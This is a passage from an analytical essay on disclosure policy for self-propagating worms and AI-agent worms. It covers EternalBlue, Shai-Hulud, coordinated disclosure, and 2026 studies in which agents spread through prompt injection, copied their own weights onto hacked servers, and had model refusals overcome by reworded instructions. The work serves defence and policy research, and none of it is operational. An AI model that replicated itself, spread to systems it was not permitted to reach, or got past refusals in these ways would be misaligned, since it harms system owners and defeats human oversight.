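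The leak probably gave WannaCry, which already existed, its ability to spread. Security researchers had found an early version on 9 February that encrypted files but had no way of spreading. The version that appeared in May spread using the leaked EternalBlue code.

The case that the leak enabled NotPetya is weaker, because the attack came after the leak but might have happened without it. According to Halstead and Righetti's timeline, NotPetya's makers started work in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, two months before they became public. NotPetya could also reach patched machines by collecting passwords with a freely available tool.

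Halstead and Righetti suggest that the states behind the two worms may have had equally good exploits of their own and kept them for espionage. Using a secret exploit in a noisy worm wastes it, because defenders then patch the flaw. An attacker can avoid that loss by using an exploit that is already public. Publication can therefore encourage an attack even when it gives the attacker no new ability.

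The leak also shows how much work it takes to turn an exploit into a damaging worm. A month later, an unknown author released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the stolen tools but had no destructive payload, and shut it down within weeks after press attention. No criminal group or lone hacker produced anything as damaging as WannaCry in the first month or two, although many would presumably have liked to. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that building the rest of the worm requires real skill. Releasing complete worm code would give attackers that part.

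Defenders got little from the leak itself. A private warning had led Microsoft to release a patch a month earlier. At most, publication may have persuaded some administrators to install it sooner.

### Shai-Hulud

The criminals behind the Shai-Hulud worm published its source code while still using it. The worm steals passwords and access keys from software developers, then uses them to insert itself into the packages those developers publish, which other programmers install. According to ReversingLabs (2026), a wave of attacks that began on 11 May 2026 compromised more than 150 packages, including some connected with the AI company Mistral. On 12 May, researchers found the source code in several GitHub repositories.

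In a note, the group, TeamPCP, told users to change the keys and control servers as needed and described the worm as "vibe coded", meaning that an AI system had written much of it. The cash contest, which TeamPCP announced with the criminal forum BreachForums, required proof of an intrusion. Entrants who caused more damage further down the chain of software users had a better chance of winning.

GitHub removed the repositories, but forks survived. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* reported about a week later that GitHub had removed them quickly, but not before other criminals got the code. OX Security said that independent attackers were already modifying it, and SecurityWeek added that they were using their versions in new attacks. These early accounts don't give the number of clones or identify a victim who would have been safe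 without the release.

Several specialists predicted a sharp rise in such attacks. The prediction is plausible, but most of those quoted work for companies that sell protection against them. A rise would also be hard to attribute to publication, because attacks were already increasing before 12 May, TeamPCP kept attacking afterwards, and the contest gave people a reason to attack as well as the means. Publication probably caused the modified versions, as it did with Mirai, but the number of additional attacks it caused is unknown.

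The release may have made attribution harder, perhaps on purpose. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo suggested that TeamPCP wanted to be able to blame copycats for its own attacks. Softpedia had reported that Mirai's author had the same motive and hoped other people's botnets would conceal his. A researcher who publishes a worm for good reasons also helps criminals hide, because the published code no longer links an attack to a particular person or group.

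Defenders learned a good deal from the Shai-Hulud source, mostly through an analysis by the monitoring company Datadog. The source lists more than 100 file locations that the worm searches, which Datadog called a checklist of what attackers consider valuable. Administrators can use the list to decide what to move or monitor. Datadog also examined a "deadman switch" that wipes the user's system if someone revokes a stolen GitHub access key. Victims would normally revoke stolen keys first, so it helps them to know that they need to secure the machine's files before doing so.

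Each build of the worm from source scrambles its text with a new random passphrase, so defenders can't rely on the fingerprint of one build to detect another. They have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as a program reading many password files, and that method produces more mistakes.

Some of this knowledge didn't depend on the release, because researchers had already studied the worm's compiled files in some depth. The source code made the analysis faster and more complete, but only a few competent analysts needed to see it for defenders to benefit. The harm came from making it available to everyone. If TeamPCP had lost the code to a security company instead of publishing it, defenders could have learned nearly all the same lessons.

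### What stronger models would add

Historical cases can't show what happens when AI systems supply the skills that most attackers lack. The most detailed attempt to quantify this is the 2026 study by Halstead and Righetti for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI models helped more people write powerful exploits. It doesn't estimate what publishing an agent's code would add, so none of its figures can be used directly as a measure of the harm from a release.

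Its central claim is that the main bottleneck is the "elite exploit", which works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and affects software on more than ten million systems. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one. If ordinary hackers could write them, the supply would be large and the price would collapse. Past worms also support the claim. Individuals launched many large outbreaks before 2005, when security was weaker, but the only major ones since 2009 came shortly after the EternalBlue leak.

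To estimate the effect of removing the bottleneck, Halstead and Righetti combined their own model with their small survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Only eight of the 21 respondents in the first round and four of the 17 in the second were cybersecurity experts. Respondents imagined an AI model that anyone could download, with no safeguards, and that let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit in three months.

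| Estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With AI able to help write elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

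The model gives a smaller increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti find the survey's starting figures for total damage implausible. WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, an average of something like $1 billion a year since 2009. That is a tenth or less of what respondents expected without further progress in AI. The relative increase, between two and five times, is probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

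The survey also asked about two ways of limiting the risk. One was to keep the model proprietary, with refusals and other safeguards. The other was to give vetted defenders, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, unrestricted use of the model for four months before the public could download it. The median expert and median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but individual answers differed widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws, and some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

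Evidence that users patch quickly gives some reason for hope. Halstead and Righetti think that users of common software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months of release. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, 80% of the servers had the patch within ten days. But users can't install a patch until it exists, and a head start doesn't help protect a device whose maker no longer issues patches. A head start on agent code would also help only if defenders could act on it. If they have a tool that finds flaws for four months, they can repair those flaws, but from a worm they may learn only how it behaves.

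The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It surveyed experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. The questions concerned a hypothetical event, and respondents could not discuss their answers. The survey ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at writing exploits, and the forecasts that the imagined capability would arrive around 2030 already look too late. The study also excludes worms that change their own code after release, which leaves out much of what makes a self-propagating agent different.

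Its estimates can still show how model capability and publication interact. It gives an individual professional hacker a 0.1% chance of being able to write an elite exploit in a year, and an 8% chance of completing the rest of a worm if someone supplied the exploit, for a combined chance of 0.008%. If published worm code raised the 8% to 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the combined chance would rise to 0.05%, an increase of about 0.04 percentage points. If AI had already raised the chance of writing the exploit to 25%, the same publication would raise the combined chance from 2% to 12.5%, an increase of 10.5 points, or about 250 times as much.

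That comparison probably overstates the change, because a model good enough to write the exploit could presumably help with the rest of the worm. The direction of the change still seems right, since worm code adds little while exploits are scarce but can add a great deal once they are common.

### A break-even calculation

An author can compare the benefits and harms of a release without knowing the exact probability of disaster, by asking how large that probability would have to be to cancel the benefit. If the release is worth *B* to defenders and the attack it might enable would cost *L*, the break-even probability is

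*p* = *B* / *L*

If publishing the code brings a benefit of $1 million, an added 0.1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage cancels it, since 0.1% of $1 billion is $1 million. For a $10 billion attack, an added 0.01% chance is enough. The probability covers the whole time the code stays in circulation, so a release that adds 0.02% a year reaches 0.1% in five years.

The inputs are very uncertain. The benefit would be $1 million if, for example, 1,000 security teams each saved ten hours of work worth $100 an hour, but the code's author may not know whether 100 teams will use it or 10,000. An attack could cost about $1 billion, as WannaCry did, or close to the $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for a worst-case version of the 2017 worms. The table gives the break-even probability for each combination of benefit and cost.

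| Benefit to defenders | $1 billion attack | $10 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, and the author still has to judge whether the release adds more or less than the figure chosen. Past attacks are too rare to settle this. Two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, or about one every eight years, but with so few events the true average could be anything from one every two years to one every 65. A release that raised the annual chance from 12.5% to 12.6% would add enough expected damage within a year to cancel a $1 million benefit, and that increase is too small to detect in any record of attacks.

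Small improvements in defence are just as hard to detect and can be just as valuable. A 12.5% annual chance of a $1 billion attack is an expected loss of $125 million a year, so a release that helped defenders reduce that loss by 1% would be worth $1.25 million a year. Someone who opposes publication because of a tiny added risk should therefore also count tiny reductions in risk, and an author who claims such reductions should be able to explain which defenders would act differently and how.

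The calculation is most useful for comparing ways of publishing. Suppose a written account without the code would give defenders $800,000 of the $1 million benefit. Releasing the code would then add only $200,000, which an added 0.02% chance of a $1 billion attack would cancel. An author who can't estimate the probabilities can still ask defenders what the code would let them do that the written account wouldn't.

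## Whom to tell before publishing

The order in which people learn about the code matters, and an author who asks defenders what it would let them do has already begun telling people. If the maker of a vulnerable framework learns about a worm when everyone else does, the framework's users are exposed until the maker can write a fix. The usual way to avoid this is coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the weakness, then publishing after an agreed time. It works best when one organisation makes the software and can repair it, which is often not the case for self-propagating agents.

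### The procedure

The process starts when somebody finds a weakness and reports it to the vendor, meaning whoever makes the software, even volunteers who give it away. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University divides what follows into phases. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the weakness is real and decides how urgent it is, then writes and tests a fix. Until the fix is ready, everyone involved keeps the details private, an arrangement called an embargo. The public then learns about both the weakness and the fix, ideally on the same day, and the people who run the software install the fix.

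CERT/CC adapted these phases from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard for how a vendor handles a report internally. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how the vendor deals with outsiders, mainly when receiving reports and publishing advisories.

Most of the disagreement is about how long the embargo should last. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using it, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC tells the vendor its plans beforehand and publishes the vendor's side of any disagreement.

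Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the deadline is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the team has granted exceptions only five times in 12 years.

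The November change also removed the extra time users had to install a patch. Previously, if a vendor issued a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. If the fix came on day 85, Project Zero published on day 115. Now it publishes on day 90, which gives users five days. For the moment, users get slightly more time than before if the vendor fixes the flaw early. For a fix on day 47, they now have 43 days instead of 30.

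### When the vendor does not act

Vendors sometimes stop replying. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* attributes this mostly to shifting priorities and recommends giving the vendor the benefit of the doubt and trying again. A finder who decides to publish anyway should first give the vendor advance notice and perhaps a draft, which may reveal a misunderstanding. The finder can also ask an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a national computer-security response team, to step in. If coordination has plainly failed, CERT/CC accepts that publishing early may be better than keeping information from people who could use it to defend themselves.

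If a vendor answers that it won't fix the problem, Google Project Zero (2019) publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It argues that there is no reason to keep an issue secret if the vendor doesn't regard it as a security flaw. This gives vendors an incentive to read reports carefully before dismissing them.

Missed deadlines are uncommon. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4.5%) with no patch available. The team argues that publishing them helped attackers little, because a typical report covers only one part of a working attack and building the rest takes skill and time. Anyone who could build the rest could probably have found another flaw to use.

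That argument does not apply to a finished worm, because it contains all the parts. Project Zero concedes that attackers may quickly reuse a complete chain of exploits. An expired deadline is therefore a good reason to describe a weakness the vendor has neglected, but a poor reason to publish a program that exploits it and copies itself.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

When the Morris worm struck in November 1988, nobody was in charge of responding to an attack on the whole internet, so those fighting the worm had to rely on personal contacts. In response, DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon later that month to give experts a permanent point of contact. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) dates the team's work on disclosure from that founding.

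The outbreak also led to an early dispute about publishing a worm's code. Within days, teams at Berkeley and MIT had decompiled the worm into readable source code. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what the worm did to a machine had good reason to ask for a copy, but somebody with the source could also correct Morris's mistakes and release the worm again while many machines were still vulnerable. The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, asked Purdue University to remove details of the worm's workings from its computers.

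As a compromise, Eugene Spafford at Purdue published a description of the program within weeks. It was detailed enough for readers to understand the program, but he left out almost all the source code because he worried that so many machines were still vulnerable. Decompiled versions eventually became public, but by then they were probably of little use to an attacker because administrators had had time to close the holes. In the meantime, Spafford's description gave defenders most of what they needed.

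### The case for full disclosure and the vendors' reply

Supporters of full disclosure want people who find a flaw to publish everything immediately, including enough detail for others to test their own systems. They argue that a vendor that receives a private report has no reason to hurry, since its customers don't know anything is wrong. Attackers may already know about the flaw, and administrators can't switch off a vulnerable program if nobody tells them it's vulnerable.

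Experience offers this argument considerable support. Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade before adopting deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. When CERT announced its 45-day wait in 2000, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor helped "the bad guys", who did not need 45 days. He also had some sympathy for CERT, which he thought would be criticised whatever it did.

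Vendors reply that early publication harms the people it is meant to help, because attackers can use the details immediately, while most users can do nothing with them until a fix exists. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed the practice for a series of worms, including Code Red and Nimda, and said that researchers were supplying the blueprints. He objected mainly to published exploit code. The vendors' case against publishing such code is strong, but it is weaker against a plain warning that names the product and explains how to reduce the risk.

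A fixed deadline is a compromise between the two positions. The vendor gets time to write a patch, but it can't postpone publication indefinitely. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and a shorter limit wouldn't help. It also thinks permanent silence would fail, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

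AI has strengthened the case for shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that language models make attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details secret after the patch appears protects few people. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

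Vendors warned Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes. They also expected companies to fix flaws with short deadlines before more serious ones, and some to give up on deadlines they could not meet. The team partly agreed, so it phased in the change over 14 months.

These arguments concern flaws that someone else could find independently, such as a weakness in an agent framework that an attacker with a good model may soon discover. They apply less to a worm built around that weakness, because keeping the worm private does not leave users with unpatched software.

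### Two agent worms disclosed in 2026

Two research teams had to make these choices in 2026. Both had built worms that spread between AI agents through the text the agents read and write, without needing a conventional software flaw.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* covers three open-source frameworks. In closed tests, the worm needed no human action after the first message and spread through a chain of three transmissions between agents running on different frameworks. The researchers told the maintainers before publishing and did not name the frameworks. They also withheld the version numbers, the files involved, the text of the worm and the scripts that ran it, but published the type of weakness, their method of searching for it and a defence.

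Publishing the defence early was useful because any framework can adopt it. The defence tracks text from untrusted sources. If an agent has saved such text to a file, the framework won't let the agent read it back while the agent can still do anything risky, such as run commands or message other agents. If the agent must read something untrusted for the first time, such as an email, it loses those powers until a check outside the model restores them. The paper includes a proof that a worm can't complete its cycle under these rules. The proof assumes that the framework controls every such read and every risky action. Achieving that control would take a good deal of work in frameworks that give agents direct access to a machine's files.

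Withholding the names has drawbacks too. Few popular frameworks fit a description like this one, so a determined attacker can test them all. Meanwhile, ordinary users don't know whether the warning applies to them.

AgentWorm, first called ClawWorm, names OpenClaw as the target of its worm, which spreads from agent to agent. A trial succeeded only if the worm survived a restart, carried out its task and passed itself on. This happened in 63% of trials across five language models. An earlier version reported 85%, but for a single model, so the rate probably fell because the later version added models that resisted better. The researchers ran the tests on a private network with few of the distractions of a real chat channel, and they expect a real outbreak to be slower.

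The team reported the weakness through the security section of OpenClaw's GitHub page before submitting the paper. The ethics section of the earlier version did not mention this report, so it is unclear whether OpenClaw was told before the first preprint appeared. The team withheld the parts of the worm that would most help an attacker. It planned to release material that defenders could use to repeat the tests, and to agree on the contents with OpenClaw after the project had dealt with the report. Neither team announced a completed fix.

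OpenClaw's users already had a defense, however. The framework included a sandbox, a sealed area that keeps an agent's changes away from the rest of the machine, and switching it on reduced AgentWorm's success rate to zero. Preventing the agent from running unapproved commands stopped the worm from doing its task but not from spreading. The strictest published written warnings for OpenClaw agents only cut the success rate from 65% to 37% in tests with four of the models.

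Hardly anyone seems to have used the sandbox. The researchers found 50 configuration files on GitHub from working or backed-up installations, and none had it switched on. The sample is small, and people who post their settings in public may not be typical. But 29 of the 36 backups required a password or similar check for access to the agent, so many of these owners had thought about security and protected a different part of the system.

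A user can switch on a sandbox the same day, so naming the product early did more good here than it would for a flaw that only the vendor can repair. An author in this position could publish that advice immediately while keeping all details of the attack under embargo.

The maintainers may also disagree that there is anything to fix. One published version of OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that rely only on prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent reads) unless they also get past a security boundary such as the sandbox. OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default and describes the result as expected behaviour, because it assumes that each agent has one trusted user. This position is coherent for a personal assistant, but it fits less well once people put their agents in group channels where strangers can write. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* identifies this as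 the situation in which these worms can spread.

A finder whose report falls outside the policy can ask the maintainers to change a default setting rather than to treat the report as a bug. If they refuse, the finder can follow Project Zero's practice and publish the weakness with the maintainers' reasons for refusing. The working worm can stay private in either case.

### Weaknesses that no single vendor can fix

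#### A design that many frameworks share

AgentWorm also worked on a second framework, and its makers concluded that the weakness comes from the design of such agents. An agent that remembers what it reads, trusts its own notes and can act on them is vulnerable no matter who wrote its code. CERT/CC met the same problem with image classifiers and similar systems. Almost any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, will give wrong answers if somebody alters the input in the right way. The inventors of the method could do nothing about products already in use, and nobody had a list of the companies that had built them.

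Telling every affected project would be fairer, but an embargo becomes less secure with each person who joins it. If each maintainer has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three maintainers and about 40% with 50. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor, partly because of leaks and partly because large groups take longer to release a patch. CERT/CC shares more widely, with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure.

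The first project to fix a shared weakness also exposes the others. Most agent frameworks are open source, so their fixes become public as soon as they reach the repository. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as nearly equivalent to disclosure. An attacker who reads one framework's patch can look for the same weakness in the rest. The author should try to get the main frameworks to agree on a single date for releasing their fixes, and should keep the group small enough to make agreement realistic. The author can tell smaller projects on that date and give them advice that doesn't depend on a patch.

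#### Software with thousands of forks

A fork doesn't receive the original project's fixes unless its owner copies them across. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, called a similar delay in phones and other devices the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may have fixed its software, but users remain exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update and they install it.

Project Zero responded by announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Phone makers could then ask the chip company about the report. An agent worm's author could make a similar announcement for the owners of forks, who are almost impossible to reach individually. Many forks are abandoned copies that nobody runs, so the author should put any remaining effort into contacting the owners of the few with many users.

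An announcement also shows attackers where to look. In 2025, Project Zero thought this hardly mattered, since everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. It may matter more now that an attacker can have a model search a named product for flaws for a week. If an agent framework is already known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, the announcement probably gives attackers little new information.

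#### Replication as a feature

Automaton is designed to start copies of itself, so a report that it does so does not identify a defect. Its developers could fix a particular error, such as a child agent that ignores its spending limit, but they could not remove replication without ending the project. Developers who release a framework like this are also its vendor, so they have nobody to report to in the usual sense.

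A worm like the Toronto one presents the same difficulty. An embargo can't end with a fix in either case, but it can give other organisations time to prepare. The worm's makers should still report the individual flaws it used in testing.

### Whom to tell instead

If nobody can fix the weakness, the author should look for people who can interrupt a running copy or warn those it might reach. The table lists the main candidates.

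| Whom to tell | What they can do with a warning | What remains out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Framework maintainers | Change default settings and warn users | Forks, and users who don't update |
| Companies that host models | Refuse requests, close accounts and test whether their models go along with the attack | Agents that run on open-weight models |
| Developers of open-weight models | Train the next version to resist or refuse | Copies that people have already downloaded |
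| Cloud hosting companies | Limit new accounts, look for servers that set up further servers, and shut them down | Other companies' servers and hijacked home devices |
| National cyber agencies and response teams | Warn operators of important systems, find the right contacts and coordinate many vendors | Software and machines that belong to others |

Whom to tell depends on what the code needs in order to run. A company that hosts models is the most useful contact for an agent like Automaton as shipped. For a worm that carries its own open-weight model, a national agency that can warn hospitals and power companies is a better contact. The Toronto team consulted Canadian authorities about their worm.

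Some of this information should stay private even after the author publishes. If an agent makes an unusual pattern of requests each time it starts a copy, the hosting company can use that pattern to find the agent. Anyone running the agent can change the pattern once it is public, so the author can give such details to the company and leave them out of the paper. Few of these organisations need the program itself. A record of the agent's requests is usually enough for a model provider, and a list of the weaknesses it exploited is enough for an agency that has to warn others.

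National agencies are also useful when the author can't find anyone else to contact. CISA, the US cyber agency, helped write government guidance on disclosure programmes. The guidance is mainly for suppliers and encourages them to tell researchers clearly how to report a weakness without fear of undue legal action. CPO Magazine reports that it also covers using government teams and independent intermediaries when a supplier's own programme is inadequate or missing. An author reporting a weakness that affects twenty small projects could reasonably ask such a team to take over the coordination.

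Before telling an agency, however, the author should find out who else will see the report. Some cyber agencies belong to intelligence services or work closely with them, and those services may keep an unpatched flaw for their own use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. An author worried about this can tell the vendor first, or report to several countries' response teams at once, so that no single government controls what happens next.

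The length of notice should depend on what the author asks for. CERT/CC's 45 days are meant to allow time for a patch. A hosting company that only has to add a limit for new accounts may need a week, while a model developer that wants to retrain a model may need months. The author should ask each organisation what it would do and by when, and name a publication date in the first message. If a company answers that it plans no action, waiting longer for it achieves nothing. If several give specific plans that would stop most copies, the author has a good reason to delay. If none can stop the copies, that is a strong reason not to publish the code.

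## How much to publish

An author who decides against publishing the code still has to decide what else to release. They can announce the result, describe part of the method, share the program with people they trust or release it in pieces. Releasing more makes the result easier to check and more useful to defenders, but it also leaves attackers with less to build themselves.

### The options from least to most open

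An author who publishes nothing can still brief a national agency or the companies concerned. An author can also publish findings without the method, reporting what the code did, how often, and against what kind of machine. A redacted paper also explains how the program works but omits the parts that would most help someone rebuild it. Under vetted access, approved applicants get the program itself. A staged release gives everyone the material in steps, with time to observe the effects of each, while a full release gives everyone the code at once.

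| Option | Readers checking the result | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Nothing to check | Only those the author briefs can prepare | Nothing, unless the work leaks |
| Findings without method | Can check whether the numbers agree | A warning, and perhaps signs to look for | Learn that the attack is possible |
| Redacted paper | Can judge the experiment but not repeat it | Enough to plan general protections | A direction to follow, with the hardest parts left to build |
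| Vetted access | Approved researchers can repeat it | Approved teams can test against the real program | Nothing directly, but any recipient may leak it |
| Staged release | Can check more at each stage | Time to prepare between stages | The same material, but later |
| Full code | Anyone can repeat it | Anyone can test against the real program | A working program to run or alter |

An author can choose a different option for each part of the work. The test network, the records of the runs, the agent's instructions and the agent's code carry different risks, and a reader who wants to check a result may need only one or two of them. The author also limits what can leak by deciding what to build. For example, Guan and colleagues left stealth features out of their Toronto worm unless they needed them to show that the threat was real.

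### Staged release and structured access since 2019

The best-known staged release was of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, almost nine months after the announcement, it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University had already published their own re-creation of the full model in August, about six months after the announcement.

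Staging is useful only if the author can learn something between stages and would act on it. OpenAI could watch how people misused a small model before it released a larger one. With a self-propagating agent, the first sign of misuse may be an outbreak, so releasing a weak version to see what happens would be risky. An author can instead stage the release by component, starting with the test network, adding a defence once others have tried it, and leaving the agent until last or keeping it private. The AgentWorm team's plan to agree with OpenClaw on what to release is a step toward this kind of staging.

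Structured access lets people use a system on its owner's computers without receiving a copy. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, and Toby Shevlane named the approach in 2022. Anthropic used a form of it for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, Anthropic offered the model to a consortium of dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The Greek Courier's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) describes this as the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a system too dangerous to release to the public.

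For a worm, structured access would mean the author keeps the program and runs it for other people. A security company could send its detection software, and the author would install it on the test network, start the worm and return the results. Outsiders could not leak the code because they would never receive it. But the author would have to staff the laboratory for as long as people wanted tests, and sceptics would have to trust the author to run them honestly.

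### Morris II

In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described the worm Morris II, a self-replicating prompt for AI email assistants. They named it after the 1988 worm, tested it on assistants they had built themselves, reported the problem to OpenAI and Google, and published their code on GitHub.

No publicly known outbreak seems to have come from that code, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was safe. In 2024 few people let an assistant read and send their email unsupervised, so the worm had few places to spread. Many more people do now, and the code is still available.

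The benefit is also hard to measure. Both research teams that published larger replication experiments in 2026 cite Morris II as a forerunner, but they could have learned what they cite from the paper alone.

### Palisade's open release

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* on 7 May 2026. Unlike the agents in the Fudan tests, Palisade's agent had to break into a machine before it could copy anything there. The researchers set up a second machine hosting a website with one planted weakness. They told the agent to get in, obtain login details, copy a model and the agent software across, and start them. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

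Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). These figures exclude refusals, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 82 (about 15%). Neither model has access to its own weights, so both installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre GPU, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%).

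Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single instruction. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread in a chain to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The researchers then stopped the test. They had rented all four servers, so the copying was authorised. But the servers had public internet addresses, and a setting on each one pointed the agent to the next. This is weaker containment than a network with no outside connection.

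Outside specialists mostly questioned how much the result meant for real networks. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the agent carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks. Another critic, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called it a worm with a planner attached. The experts also pointed out that copying such large models would produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and the larger Qwen model is about 119 GB.

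Palisade concedes much of this. Its targets had no firewalls or monitoring, and real websites rarely expose login details as these did. The agent was also told which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find a reachable, vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU, and Palisade thinks this search would probably be the main obstacle.

Palisade presented the work as a warning. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes its view that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Palisade also built a public simulator of how such agents might spread. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator shows what would happen if agents were as effective in the real world as in the tests. The critics doubt that they would be.

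Palisade's paper gives no reason for publishing the code. The public material includes the target machines, the instructions to the agents, the setup scripts and records of the runs. The release probably helps attackers less than readers might expect from the success rates, because the models and the agent software for the Qwen tests were already public and the agent does not search for victims. The instructions are the hardest part to justify releasing. Palisade tried 22 versions and found that changing the wording could overcome a model's refusal, so the published set saves an attacker some trial and error. Palisade could have withheld the instructions and still published the target machines and an edited version of the run records.

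The released code is also likely to become more effective as models improve, because anyone who downloads it can connect it to a newer model. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81% of runs at the same task.

### Toronto's redacted paper

The Toronto group released its paper on 2 June 2026. Guan and colleagues built a closed virtual network of 33 Linux, Windows and smart devices, each with at least one common weakness. They tested the worm in 15 week-long runs, each starting from one machine. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and had working copies on 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. It needed about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training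 ended.

Specialists disagreed about how alarming the worm was. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman (*A new AI-powered computer worm*, 2026) that it was "bigger than Mythos" because a generic open-weight model was enough to run it. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, replied that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other defences that could change the outcome. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other. O'Reilly also thought that defenders could detect the large model files moving between machines, though this would become harder as models shrink.

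Unlike Palisade, Guan and colleagues explained their release decision at length. They argue on the project's website that criminals and states are probably doing similar research, so keeping the findings secret would be unethical. Nicolas Papernot, whose laboratory did the work, said in the University of Toronto article *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that his group needed to understand the threat before "bad actors figured it out for themselves". A later university article, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, describes the aim as giving defenders a head start.

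The team withheld the code, the model's name, and parts of the agent's design and tools. For each detail, the team considered how much omitting it would impair other researchers' understanding of the threat. The team plans to release the test network and describe its containment practices when the paper is formally published.

The team also promised that qualified researchers could request the program for defensive work, subject to checks and a usage agreement, once the University of Toronto had set up a process. That process does not seem to have opened yet. According to the project's website, the team and the university are still working on it, and neither appears to have announced that it is taking applications. For now, outsiders have only the redacted paper. An author who offers vetted access in answer to critics should say when it will open, who will judge the applications and by what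 criteria.

| | Palisade | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Machines with one planted weakness each, attacked one at a time | 33 machines with common weaknesses on one closed network |
| Main result | Working copy in 81% of runs with Opus 4.6 and 33% with GPT-5.4, excluding refusals | Working copies on about 62% of machines after a week |
| Agent software | Mostly general-purpose | Built for the worm |
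| Code and instructions | Public | Withheld |
| Model | Named | Not named |
| Test network | Public | Promised on formal publication |
| Reasons for the release decision | None given | Explained in the paper and on a website |

The percentages in the table are not comparable because they measure different things. Palisade counted the runs in which an agent placed a working copy on one machine. Toronto counted the machines running the worm after many copies had tried for a week, often repeatedly, to spread.

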